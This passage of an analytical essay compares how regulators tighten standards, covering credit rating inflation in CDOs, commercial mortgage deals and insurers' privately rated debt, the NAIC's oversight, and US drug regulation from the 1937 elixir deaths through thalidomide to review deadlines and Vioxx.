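The agencies replied that they had made honest forecasts from the available history and that the housing crash was worse than almost anyone expected. Moody's told Congress that it had seen the subprime market weakening and had adjusted its standards, but had not anticipated how big the problem would be, according to *Rating agencies defend subprime role before Congress*. Barnes said much the same for S&P. Past experience partly supported them. Raiter himself testified that no mortgage security had ever gone from AAA to default before this crisis. D'Erchia pointed out that even in the first half of 2007 the late payments had not yet produced significant losses, and that late payments had not always led to such losses in the past.

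This defence is convincing about the size of the crash but weaker on whether the agencies used the history they had. The 2004 analysis was also a forecast from past loans. It used more than four times as many loans as the model in use, but S&P postponed the version of the model built on the analysis. A lack of data did not force the agencies to be optimistic, either. Cifuentes described rating the first CDOs of emerging-market debt at Moody's from 1996, when the data were also thin. His team made conservative assumptions and tested how much errors in the data could change the ratings. He said all of those CDOs did very well.

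The emails in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 final report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, are evidence of commercial pressure. But investigators picked these few dozen damning messages from hundreds of thousands of documents, so they can't establish how often such pressure changed a rating.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) provides a more systematic test, covering 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. It uses data from one of the three big rating agencies, which it does not name, to compare the share of each CDO that the agency's model would have graded AAA with the share that actually received that grade. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and the average excess was 12.1% of the CDO.

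Analysts are supposed to use judgement as well as a model, so an AAA slice larger than the model supported does not prove wrongdoing. But insurance, other protections and the experience of a CDO's managers did not explain the differences. The largest additions went to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA slice of 42.6% on average, and the actual slice was 69.4%. In the top fifth, where the model already supported 85.3%, the agency added almost nothing. CDOs with larger additions also suffered more downgrades later, which is hard to explain if analysts were correcting the model's mistakes.

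Griffin and Tang also found that the agency departed from its published limit on the probability of default for an AAA slice. Only 1.4% of the CDOs that closed before April 2007 met that limit, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its published limits. They put the effect on the value of the whole sample at about $86 billion.

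The comparison uses the agency's own model as the benchmark, so it does not count errors in that model, such as too low a default correlation. Around 1 April 2007, three months before the mass downgrades, the agency began holding most new CDOs to its published limit, but it continued to apply the laxer limit to CDOs it had already rated.

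## Credit ratings since the crisis, from mortgage deals to insurers' private loans

After mortgage securities collapsed, rating agencies had good reason to correct the assumptions that had failed. For example, they had set default correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, too low. Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, examined the agencies' assumptions for collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which resemble the CDOs of the previous decade but hold loans to companies. The agencies assumed a correlation of 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. Nickerson and Griffin estimated 0.12, so the agencies had closed less than a fifth of the gap between their original assumption and that estimate.

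Loans default independently at a correlation of 0 and always default together at a correlation of 1. If two loans each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that both default is 1% at a correlation of 0, 1.09% at 0.01, 1.27% at 0.03 and 2.08% at 0.12. As with mortgage pools, the difference matters most to the senior slices.

Nickerson and Griffin's estimate is higher because it includes two reasons companies fail together. Companies' measurable risks tend to worsen at the same time, and they share risks that the models leave out, which economists call frailty. With both included, the agencies' assumption understates the credit risk of CLOs by 26%. The estimate of 0.12 is uncertain too, because waves of company defaults are rare, but it would have to be four times too high for 0.03 to be right.

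### How S&P won back a market

Competition between rating agencies can also weaken a stricter standard. After the crisis, seven or eight agencies competed to rate commercial mortgage securities, according to *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016). These securities are backed by loans on offices, shopping malls, hotels and other commercial property. About a third of the market was fusion deals, which mix large loans with many small ones.

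In December 2010, S&P changed an assumption it used to calculate the debt-service coverage ratio, which measures how well a property's income covers its loan payments. S&P based its ratings on the new ratio, but its reports to investors still showed the old one. It discovered the mismatch in July 2011, after investors asked questions, and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close. The deal fell through, and for more than a year nobody hired S&P to rate a fusion deal. In 2012 S&P published new criteria for these deals, and one fund manager told Reuters that the criteria looked like an attempt to buy market share.

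To test whether S&P had become more lenient, Baghai and Becker compared its grades with those that Moody's and Fitch gave to the same slices. Suppose that S&P and Moody's agreed on every slice before July 2011, but afterwards agreed on only eight out of ten, with S&P one notch higher on the other two. The average gap would have grown from zero to 0.2 notches. A change in loan quality couldn't explain this, because both agencies rated the same loans.

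The actual gap after S&P's exclusion was between 0.1 and 0.3 notches. It was larger for big deals and for issuers that sold many securities, whose business was worth the most. There was no such change in other commercial mortgage deals, where S&P had not lost its place. *Reputations and credit ratings* (Baghai and Becker, 2020), the published version of the study, reports that S&P's easing coincided with a partial recovery in the number of deals it rated.

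The comparison measures only relative strictness, so a tightening by Moody's and Fitch would have looked the same as a loosening by S&P. Issuers also hear each agency's preliminary view before they decide which ones to hire. If they distrusted S&P and hired it only when it was generous, a gap could appear without any change in S&P's standard. The new criteria of 2012 make a real loosening more likely. Any loosening was still tiny compared with what Griffin and Tang found in CDOs before the crisis, when the average AAA slice should have been rated BBB.

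The SEC accused S&P of knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about the ratios in 2011, and of misconduct over the criteria and related research in 2012. S&P settled the case in January 2015, agreeing to pay the SEC more than $58 million and to stop rating fusion deals for a year. By then, S&P had lost this market once because it halted a deal to check its mistake. It had later won back some of the market while giving higher ratings than its rivals.

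### A private grade for insurers' loans

Private ratings of the debt held by US life insurers are a current test of whether reviewers can tighten their standards before losses arrive. Insurers have to hold capital against their bonds in case some default, and the amount depends on each bond's rating. Under the rules before 2021, a BBB- bond required capital equal to 1.26% of its value, and a BB+ bond, rated one notch lower, required 4.46%. For a $100 million bond, the lower rating raised the capital requirement by $3.2 million.

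State regulators set these rules and coordinate them through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office can grade a security itself, but for many securities the NAIC converts an agency's rating into a regulatory grade. It treats a private letter rating, which only the paying party and a few others can see, the same as a public one.

Life insurers' holdings of privately rated debt grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to Institutional Investor's report on a Columbia Business School study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi. This debt's share of their bond portfolios rose from 1.5% to 12%. Much of it is private credit, a loose term for lending outside the public bond market, often by funds rather than banks. Small and mid-sized agencies, including Egan-Jones, KBRA and Morningstar DBRS, issue more than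 80% of the private ratings that insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025).

Part of the growth was a response to an earlier tightening of insurers' capital rules. The old rules had only six categories, and insurers had to hold no more capital for an A- bond than for an AAA bond, so they could earn more by choosing the riskiest bonds in each category. After nearly a decade of work, the NAIC replaced the six categories with twenty in 2021. The capital required for an AAA bond fell from 0.39% of its value to 0.16%, while the requirement for an A- bond rose to 1.02%.

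Gschossmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit*, found that the insurers facing the largest increases in required capital then bought more privately rated bonds. Among bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter, privately rated ones required less capital than comparable publicly rated ones, by about 1.9% of their value. The reform appeared to make the affected insurers' portfolios safer, but about half of that improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for generous private ratings.

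### How generous the private ratings are

In an early attempt to measure the problem, NAIC staff examined 109 securities that moved from a Securities Valuation Office grade to a private rating in 2023. About 97% received a better grade, and the average improvement across the group was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The average gap was 3.01 notches at smaller agencies and 1.9 at larger ones, according to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*. These figures probably exaggerate the general problem, because an insurer has little reason to replace the office's grade with a worse one. The office might also have been too strict.

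In May 2025 the NAIC (2025) removed the report from its website. It wanted to clarify the analysis and worried that people could misinterpret or misuse the information, but it did not say that the figures were wrong. Fitch had used the figures to argue that smaller agencies were too lenient. KBRA, which like Fitch had money at stake in the argument, accused Fitch of relying on retracted data to win private credit business.

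Two 2026 studies looked at how the bonds later performed. Li, Oh and Ricciardi counted impairments, which insurers record when they no longer expect to recover the full cost of a bond. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reported that privately rated debt was about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade, although loss rates were below 1% in mostly good years. The Columbia researchers estimated that insurers would need $4 billion to $4.5 billion more capital if the ratings matched the bonds' performance.

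Drexler and Polacek (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated default risk from illiquidity, the difficulty of selling a bond, in *Market Knows Best*. Insurers earned 1.26 percentage points more interest on new privately rated bonds than on comparable publicly rated ones. Some of the extra interest compensated them for illiquidity, since the prices of privately rated bonds reacted roughly ten times as strongly to trading volume. Ratings are supposed to measure only default risk, so judging them by the extra interest alone would exaggerate how inflated they were. Based on actual defaults from 2020 to 2025, private ratings were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among investment-grade bonds.

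Three KBRA staff members, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), dispute the Columbia study in a rebuttal published by the firm. They object that an impairment is an accounting entry that can occur without a default, and that the study gives a one-dollar impairment the same weight as a multimillion-dollar one. They also argue that the study's strongest results come from speculative-grade debt, which is about 10% of the privately rated total. Yet its capital estimate assumes that every private rating is two notches too high. Even on that assumption, they say, the extra $4 billion would equal only about 0.5% of the industry's capital.

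The objection about accounting is fair, but the Chicago study used defaults and also found inflated ratings. However, the Columbia results are strongest for speculative-grade debt and the Chicago results for investment-grade debt, so the exact number of notches is less certain than the direction of the error. KBRA's point about size is its best one, though an industry average can hide individual insurers with far more of this debt or much less spare capital.

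### The power to challenge a rating

Regulators began to tighten the rules when the market was still small. From the end of 2019, insurers had to prove that each newer privately rated security had a rating and that the agency updated it every year. From 2022, they also had to submit the agency's reasons for the rating. Since 2024, a security without this explanation has counted as roughly CCC, so the insurer must hold capital equal to 23.8% of its value.

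A more controversial proposal would let the Securities Valuation Office override a rating that differed from its own assessment by three notches or more. Money managers strongly opposed it, and some insurers suspended certain deals until the rules became clearer, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Fume at Proposal That May Crimp Private Investments* (2023). Congressional Republicans objected that the office would become an unregulated rating agency with an unfair advantage over private ones, according to Insurance Business' *Congressional Republicans take NAIC to task over proposal*.

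The NAIC responded to industry comments by adding procedural steps in 2024. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026), in *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims*, describe the resulting process:

1. A regulator or a member of the office's staff identifies a rating that looks unreasonable. If the office's credit committee agrees, it places the security under review.
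2. The office asks every insurer that holds the security for information. They have 45 days to reply and can get another 45.
3. The office analyses the security and discusses it with the insurers, who can bring in the issuer or the rating agency. The case continues only if the office's grade differs from the agency's by at least three notches.
4. A group of state regulators hears both sides and votes. If it rejects the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating if one exists. Otherwise, the office's grade applies.

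The insurer can ask for the rating to be reinstated in a later year. Sonnichsen and colleagues, who work for the NAIC, expect "very limited use" of the process, only in the most egregious cases. The three-notch threshold makes this likely, because if private ratings are typically one to three notches too high, many inflated ratings will fall short of it.

This power was planned to take effect in January 2026, but the process became usable only by that summer. According to the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force August 13, 2026, Minutes* (2026), the NAIC adopted the power on 19 November 2024, but putting it into practice depended on new technology. Regulators heard at the August 2026 meeting that the basic functions were now working. Other sources disagree about the start date. Drexler and Polacek and Private Debt Investor's *NAIC eyes new framework for regulatory credit ratings* give 1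 January 2026, and Rosanes, in *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*, also dates it to January. KBRA's *Private Credit* describes the January start as delayed.

In June 2026 an intruder obtained some of the NAIC's data, including data from rating agencies. Some agencies stopped sending their ratings, and for several weeks the NAIC could not convert ratings into regulatory grades. It expected to spend the rest of the year clearing the backlog.

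### The plan to vet rating agencies

More than 152,000 securities relied on agency ratings in 2024, too many to challenge one at a time. In May 2026 the NAIC therefore published a plan to examine the agencies themselves. Each agency currently tells the NAIC which regulatory grade each of its ratings corresponds to, and the NAIC has no process for checking this. The NAIC's *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group* (2026) papers call the practice "blind reliance".

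Under the plan, the NAIC would choose the types of debt that most need checking and test whether ratings that count as equal carry similar risk. It would then grade a sample of securities itself and ask the agencies to explain their methods. It would tolerate differences of up to three notches. Existing agencies would keep provisional acceptance for 36 months while the NAIC reviewed them. Senior committees would have to approve the most serious penalties, which could include no longer accepting an agency's ratings.

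*Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) reports that insurers, rating agencies and others submitted about 90 pages of comments. Insurers supported the idea but wanted a say before any penalty that would raise their capital requirements. S&P warned that comparing agencies with one another could encourage herd behaviour, and KBRA argued that a different opinion is not necessarily a worse one. The Pinpoint Policy Institute, a strong critic, said the plan left words such as "reasonable" and "material" undefined and might intrude on the SEC's authority over rating agencies.

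Fitch proposed judging each agency by its own record of defaults, as European and British bank regulators do. This would avoid pressure to conform and be harder to manipulate than a comparison of opinions. But much private credit is too new to have a long record, so regulators who relied on defaults could tighten their standards only after losses occurred. On 12 August the working group sent the plan back for redrafting.

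In February 2023, the NAIC decided to model the risk of CLOs itself instead of relying on agency ratings, then postponed the start several times. In August 2026, after a study by the American Academy of Actuaries, it proposed dropping the requirement and returning to agency ratings. The Academy's alternative was a new set of capital charges, with an extra charge for some thin slices rated BBB- or lower. In October, life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities, which include CLOs, according to *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026).

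### Before or after First Brands and Tricolor

In September 2025, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor went bankrupt. Their bankruptcies drew attention to private ratings, according to *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025). The chair of the bank UBS then accused insurers of rating shopping, and the governor of the Bank of England expressed doubts about the rating agencies' role, according to *Insurers and private credit* (Alternative Credit Investor, 2025).

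The power to challenge ratings counts as tightening before failure. Regulators were debating the three-notch rule in August 2023 and adopted the power in November 2024, ten months before the bankruptcies. They acted mainly on analysis, although they had already seen in the mortgage crisis what inflated ratings could do. The plan to vet agencies is harder to classify. The NAIC published it after the bankruptcies, but was already collecting data from the agencies for it by the end of 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026). The bankruptcies may have added urgency to work that would have gone ahead anyway.

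The regulators acted early but slowly. A Fitch spokesperson told The DESK that NAIC studies from 2022 had reached conclusions similar to those of the withdrawn report. Regulators could not challenge a rating until about four years after those studies, longer than the two and a half years S&P took to introduce its stricter mortgage model. The risks became more visible during that time. According to Rosanes, Fitch's default rate for US private credit reached a record 6.0% in April 2026, four months before the NAIC reported that its new process was working.

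## US drug law and the disasters of 1937 and 1961

Unlike a rating agency, which can tighten its standard by publishing new criteria, the FDA can refuse a drug only on grounds set by Congress in law. Its standard therefore depends on both the statute and what officials demand under it. The familiar history covers only changes to the statute. A poisonous medicine killed about 105 Americans in 1937, and in 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. Then the sedative thalidomide caused deformities in more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, by the FDA's estimate, and in 1962 Congress required proof that drugs worked.

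### What the reformers asked for in 1933

Under the first federal drug law, from 1906, the FDA policed labels and contamination after products had gone on sale. The law professor Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a lethal drug was legal if it had its stated strength and an accurate label. He helped FDA officials draft a replacement for the 1906 law in the spring of 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced the bill that June.

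The bill banned drugs that were dangerous when taken as the label directed, but it did not require anyone to review a drug before sale. The drafters had instructions to keep the existing system, in which the agency acted after drugs went on sale. Cavers thought licensing drugs would protect consumers far better, but he believed Congress would not have accepted it and doubted the science was ready.

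Even this milder bill stalled. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticides, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons. The Senate passed one version in 1935 and the House another in 1936, but they could not agree on who should police advertising. The Senate passed the bill again in March 1937, but the House had still not acted by that autumn.

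### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Doctors were already using sulfanilamide safely, as a tablet or powder, to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic and could damage the kidneys, but the law did not require the company to check for such reports.

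The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association received reports of deaths in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and the FDA heard three days later. It assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the elixir, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The unrecovered elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Other counts differ slightly, including one FDA figure of 107.

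The FDA could seize Massengill's Elixir Sulfanilamide only because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained no alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

### What the deaths added to the bill

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin examine whether the 1938 act fits the common story that tragedy creates regulation by provoking a public outcry. The 1937 disaster did come before the act, but the story explains only part of the law.

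Most of the act, including the ban on dangerous drugs, had been drafted before anyone took the elixir. Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that Congress would pass some new law, but he thought the disaster could well have happened even if it had already passed one of the earlier bills. Congress added review of drugs before sale after the deaths, which Cavers held "directly responsible" for the new provision. Copeland introduced the provision as a separate bill in the short session at the end of 1937, and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938. Congress then merged a fuller House version into the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June, about eight months after the first reports from Tulsa.

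A company now had to submit its safety tests before selling a new drug. The government could block the sale if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe. If it did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling.

Evidence of a public outcry is harder to find. According to a former FDA employee's review in Asterisk, Daniel Carpenter's history of FDA drug regulation, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law. Newspapers gave the deaths limited coverage, which Carpenter attributes to most victims being African-American men. Sympathy grew after an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl. Cavers's account also suggests that the public paid little attention. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA asking what had become of the bill.

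Earlier injuries had not led Congress to act either. When FDA Commissioner Walter Campbell used the elixir to argue for a stronger law, he pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years. The elixir deaths had more effect partly because reformers already had a bill before Congress and were ready to use the deaths to argue for it.

The review also reports that the FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. Officials may have wanted it, but they left it out of the 1933 draft, and FDA's *Part II*, a history of the act, does not list it among the main demands. On the public record, they asked for it only after the 1937 deaths.

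Opposition to the rest of the bill continued after the deaths. The FDA lost the fight over advertising in March 1938, five months after the poisonings, and in June the apple growers won a weakened version of the court review they wanted.

### Frances Kelsey's review of thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had helped investigate the elixir as a graduate student, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. She joined the FDA in August 1960. The next month her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. They thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a newcomer. Her oral history, published by the FDA, describes the review step by step.

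Three people examined the application, and all found faults. The chemist, who read German, found mistakes in the translations of the original studies. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals could swallow large doses without harm, but they absorbed it very poorly, so the tests were little evidence of its safety in people who absorbed more. Kelsey found that many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies, and that Merrell's claims were more favorable than the evidence supported. The FDA declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day clock, according to *Was Thalidomide Safe?* in Scientific American.

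Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose long-term thalidomide patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet. They had peripheral neuritis, a form of nerve damage that looked irreversible in some cases. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety and told it to question the doctors testing the drug, who found several more cases. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, suggested after a trip to Europe that poor diet might be the cause. In May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage without disclosing it. Murray complained to her superior that the letter was "somewhat libelous", but her superior backed her, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

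The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could harm an adult, up to nine months might harm a fetus, which cannot break down drugs as well. Doctors at the FDA were already worried about such effects. The antibiotic chloramphenicol was especially toxic to very small babies, and hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. It would not run another study, but it offered to put a warning on the label.

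In September 1961 Merrell brought in its own clinical investigators to argue for approval of thalidomide. When someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, the investigators stopped criticizing the FDA, because nobody had the data. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes a 26 September memo in which Kelsey recorded her concern about the fetus. Merrell was pressing for a decision in October so it could sell the drug by Christmas. On 30 November Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects.

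Kelsey objected to thalidomide because nobody had shown it to be safe. She had not foreseen missing limbs, and she admitted that the news surprised her. For months she didn't know that European labels already warned of nerve damage, and she never learned during the review that German doctors had noticed a rise in limb defects. One of Merrell's investigators had delivered deformed babies. H. Weicker, who was investigating the German cases, asked American medical centres whether they had seen anything similar. Only one had, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati. Weicker wrongly believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not to blame.

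### An unapproved drug with 20,000 users

The 1938 act let the government exempt experimental drugs from review when qualified experts were testing them. Merrell used its trials partly as advance marketing. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was close, and some doctors heard that they need not bother much with records. The FDA thought 30 or 40 doctors had the drug, but when it asked for a complete list in April 1962, it received more than 1,000 names.

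According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, Merrell had given over 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. The encyclopedia reports that at least 207 of these patients were pregnant and that 17 had deformed infants. Kelsey also counted about 17 American cases, but attributed only ten to the trials and the rest to tablets obtained abroad. Hooper and Henderson, in a Cato Institute article, count 12 victims. These counts are probably too low, since the FDA could not trace miscarriages and stillbirths, and many doctors kept poor records.

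Kelsey had come across the danger of loosely controlled trials years before. Two volunteers had died in a test of morphine-like drugs in South Dakota shortly before she and her husband moved there in 1952. She later said the deaths had shown the need for control over experimental drugs. Congress tightened the rules only a decade later, after a much larger disaster.

### How thalidomide revived another bill

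Senator Kefauver's bill was failing before thalidomide became news in the United States. Much of it concerned drug prices and patents, but it also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

News of the deformities alone did not rescue the bill. The FDA had known about them since November 1961, and in spring 1962 the heart specialist Helen Taussig, just back from Germany, described them to a House committee that was considering stronger drug laws. In July, Kefauver's subcommittee gave the story of Kelsey's review to *The Washington Post* in what Carpenter calls "a carefully timed leak". President Kennedy, who had opposed the bill, was soon calling it too weak, according to Hooper and Henderson. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that he demanded protection from "harmful or worthless" drugs, a phrase that covered both thalidomide and Kefauver's older cause. He signed the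 amendments on 10 October, less than three months after the newspaper story.

Hooper and Henderson point out that the law's best-known rule, which requires proof that a drug is effective, had little to do with the disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the rule would not have stopped it, and the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs.

They pay too little attention to the rest of the reform. Under the amendments and the regulations of 1963, a company had to send the FDA its safety data before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved, and report alarming side effects immediately. Senator Jacob Javits added a requirement for patients' consent after the FDA found that many of the mothers had not known thalidomide was experimental. These rules did address the way thalidomide had harmed Americans. Clarke notes in *50 Years* that the law also ended automatic approval after 60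 days. A drug could therefore no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline.

The new controls were imperfect. Kelsey recalled that companies later distributed another experimental drug, DMSO, just as widely, and that the FDA again learned afterwards which doctors had it.

Requiring proof of effectiveness may also have kept useful drugs off the market. Hooper and Henderson cite a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that approvals of new drugs after 1962 were 61% below the number he had projected. He concluded that the law had worked like an arbitrary quota rather than a filter for bad drugs. But thalidomide would have made companies more cautious even without a new law, so comparing approvals before and after 1962 doesn't show that the effectiveness rule caused the whole drop.

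### Had the FDA already become stricter?

According to Warsh (2018), Carpenter's history emphasizes that Kelsey belonged to a team that applied new professional standards to the Kevadon application. Kelsey's recollections support this. The chemist and the pharmacologist each found problems, and the FDA's paediatricians were writing guidance on drugs for infants. Around 1960 or 1961, the government prosecuted a doctor for falsifying trial records. Kelsey also demanded better evidence for Merrell's claims about the drug's benefits, although the law required only proof of safety.

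Other evidence suggests that the change was recent and uneven. Warsh, a historian, told Scientific American that before Kelsey "everything just kind of got passed". When Kelsey arrived, the FDA had only 12 or 13 medical officers for new drugs, many of them half-time, and the poor quality of the studies companies submitted shocked her. None of this evidence measures how strict reviews were across the 1950s, but it fits the arrival of some stricter reviewers by 1960 better than a general tightening of standards.

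Hooper and Henderson argue that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide if the news from Germany had come later. They rely partly on a second-hand story that Kelsey had lost some of Merrell's papers and was asking for more information to hide the loss. They attribute the story to a man who said he worked with her at Lederle Labs after her long FDA career. But Kelsey stayed at the FDA for 45 years, into her nineties, and by her own account her connection with Lederle was a teaching fellowship the company had funded in the 1950s. The letters and memos of 1961 also contain real scientific objections. Hooper and Henderson are also wrong that reviewers had no reason to suspect the drug, since Kelsey was asking about harm to the fetus before the German news.

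They could still be right about the outcome. Approval with a warning was a real possibility. Merrell had agreed to label warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy, and the FDA had accepted similar disclaimers on other drugs. Kelsey said that the nerve damage concerned her more than the risk in pregnancy. Her demands for evidence held the drug back for 14 months, and in that time its harm became clear from patients in other countries. If every country had waited as long, nobody would have learned of the danger that way.

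Kelsey could act before the disaster because the 1938 act already let the FDA reject inadequate tests. Review before sale, formal proof of effectiveness and control over trials each required a vote in Congress, and organised opponents could block a bill for years until a disaster made opposition embarrassing. But stricter practice without a new law could depend on which reviewer received the file, whereas the 1962 law bound every reviewer, including any who would have let Kevadon through.

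## Drug review before and after Vioxx

After the 1962 law ended automatic approval, reviews took much longer. Drugs approved in the 1980s took an average of 2.3 years, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. Drug companies and AIDS activists complained about the delays, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The act introduced application fees, which let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to meet deadlines for most of its decisions. It had six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, later cut to ten. The average approval time fell to 1.3 years in the 1990s.

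A review deadline doesn't change the evidence a company has to provide, and the FDA can meet the deadline by turning a drug down. The deadline loosens the standard only if reviewers who are short of time approve drugs they would otherwise have questioned.

### Whether deadlines let unsafe drugs through

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a review deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. In their original estimates, the deadline drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. Both figures were imprecise because such events are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

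The FDA published competing data on 314 new drugs that it had received from 1993 to 2004.

| Time of approval | Drugs | Withdrawn for safety | New boxed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two months before a deadline | 88 | 5 (5.7%) | 10 (11.4%) |
| Any other time | 226 | 6 (2.7%) | 19 (8.4%) |

The deadline drugs still did worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. If timing had made no difference, about three of the 88 deadline drugs would have left the market instead of five. The FDA's method could also hide part of a real effect. The FDA counted only first-round approvals as deadline approvals, so a drug that failed once and then passed just before its next deadline went into the comparison group.

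*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) examined drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were significantly more common among drugs approved near a deadline, but less common among those reviewed in under 200 days, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA-Approved Drugs Need Continued Safety Monitoring*. Fast review therefore doesn't seem dangerous in itself. Reviewers may finish early when the evidence is clear, and the greater risk may come from difficult applications still under debate near the deadline.

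Comparisons of drugs approved before and after the law are less worrying. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found that companies had withdrawn 7 of the 217 drugs approved in the 1980s (3.2%) and 11 of the 311 approved in the 1990s (3.5%). Two of those 11 had left the market before the user fees began. Charles Bennett of Northwestern University objected that Tufts had not separated ordinary approvals from accelerated ones, which rest on smaller trials.

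*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals within sixteen years of approval. It found 21.2 per 100 drugs approved before the law and 26.7 per 100 approved after it. The study could not establish that the law caused the increase, and the FDA may have become more willing to issue warnings. Boxed warnings became much more frequent in 2005, when a drug approved in 1995 was still within its sixteen years but one approved in 1985 was not.

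There is some evidence that deadlines weakened particular reviews, but little that the law made approved drugs less safe overall.

### Four years of warnings about Vioxx

Vioxx was a painkiller that Merck developed to be gentler on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. The FDA received the application on 23 November 1998 and approved it on 20 May 1999, three days before the six-month deadline. Vioxx is one of five drugs in the FDA's data that were approved just before their deadlines and later withdrawn.

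The main warning came in November 2000, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* published VIGOR, a trial comparing Vioxx with the older painkiller naproxen in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

Because no group took a placebo, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as Merck argued. To explain the whole gap between the groups, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the trial recorded few heart attacks, so the true gap could have been much smaller, and Merck's explanation wasn't absurd.

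The FDA's outside advisers discussed the findings in February 2001. That August, the cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol published an analysis in *JAMA* that raised the same concern. In September the FDA warned Merck that its advertising played down the heart attacks. The agency and Merck did not agree on a revised label until April 2002, 17 months after the trial was published. That label described the heart findings but had no boxed warning.

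The placebo comparison came from APPROVe, a trial Merck was running for another purpose, to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at about twice the rate of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug without an FDA order on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after VIGOR was published.

David Graham, a drug safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the extra risk found in studies to everyone who took the drug, so their estimate is much less certain than a count of individual victims. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, and doctors could not tell which ones Vioxx had caused. This made the harm much harder to notice than the kidney failures of 1937 or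 the birth defects that thalidomide caused.

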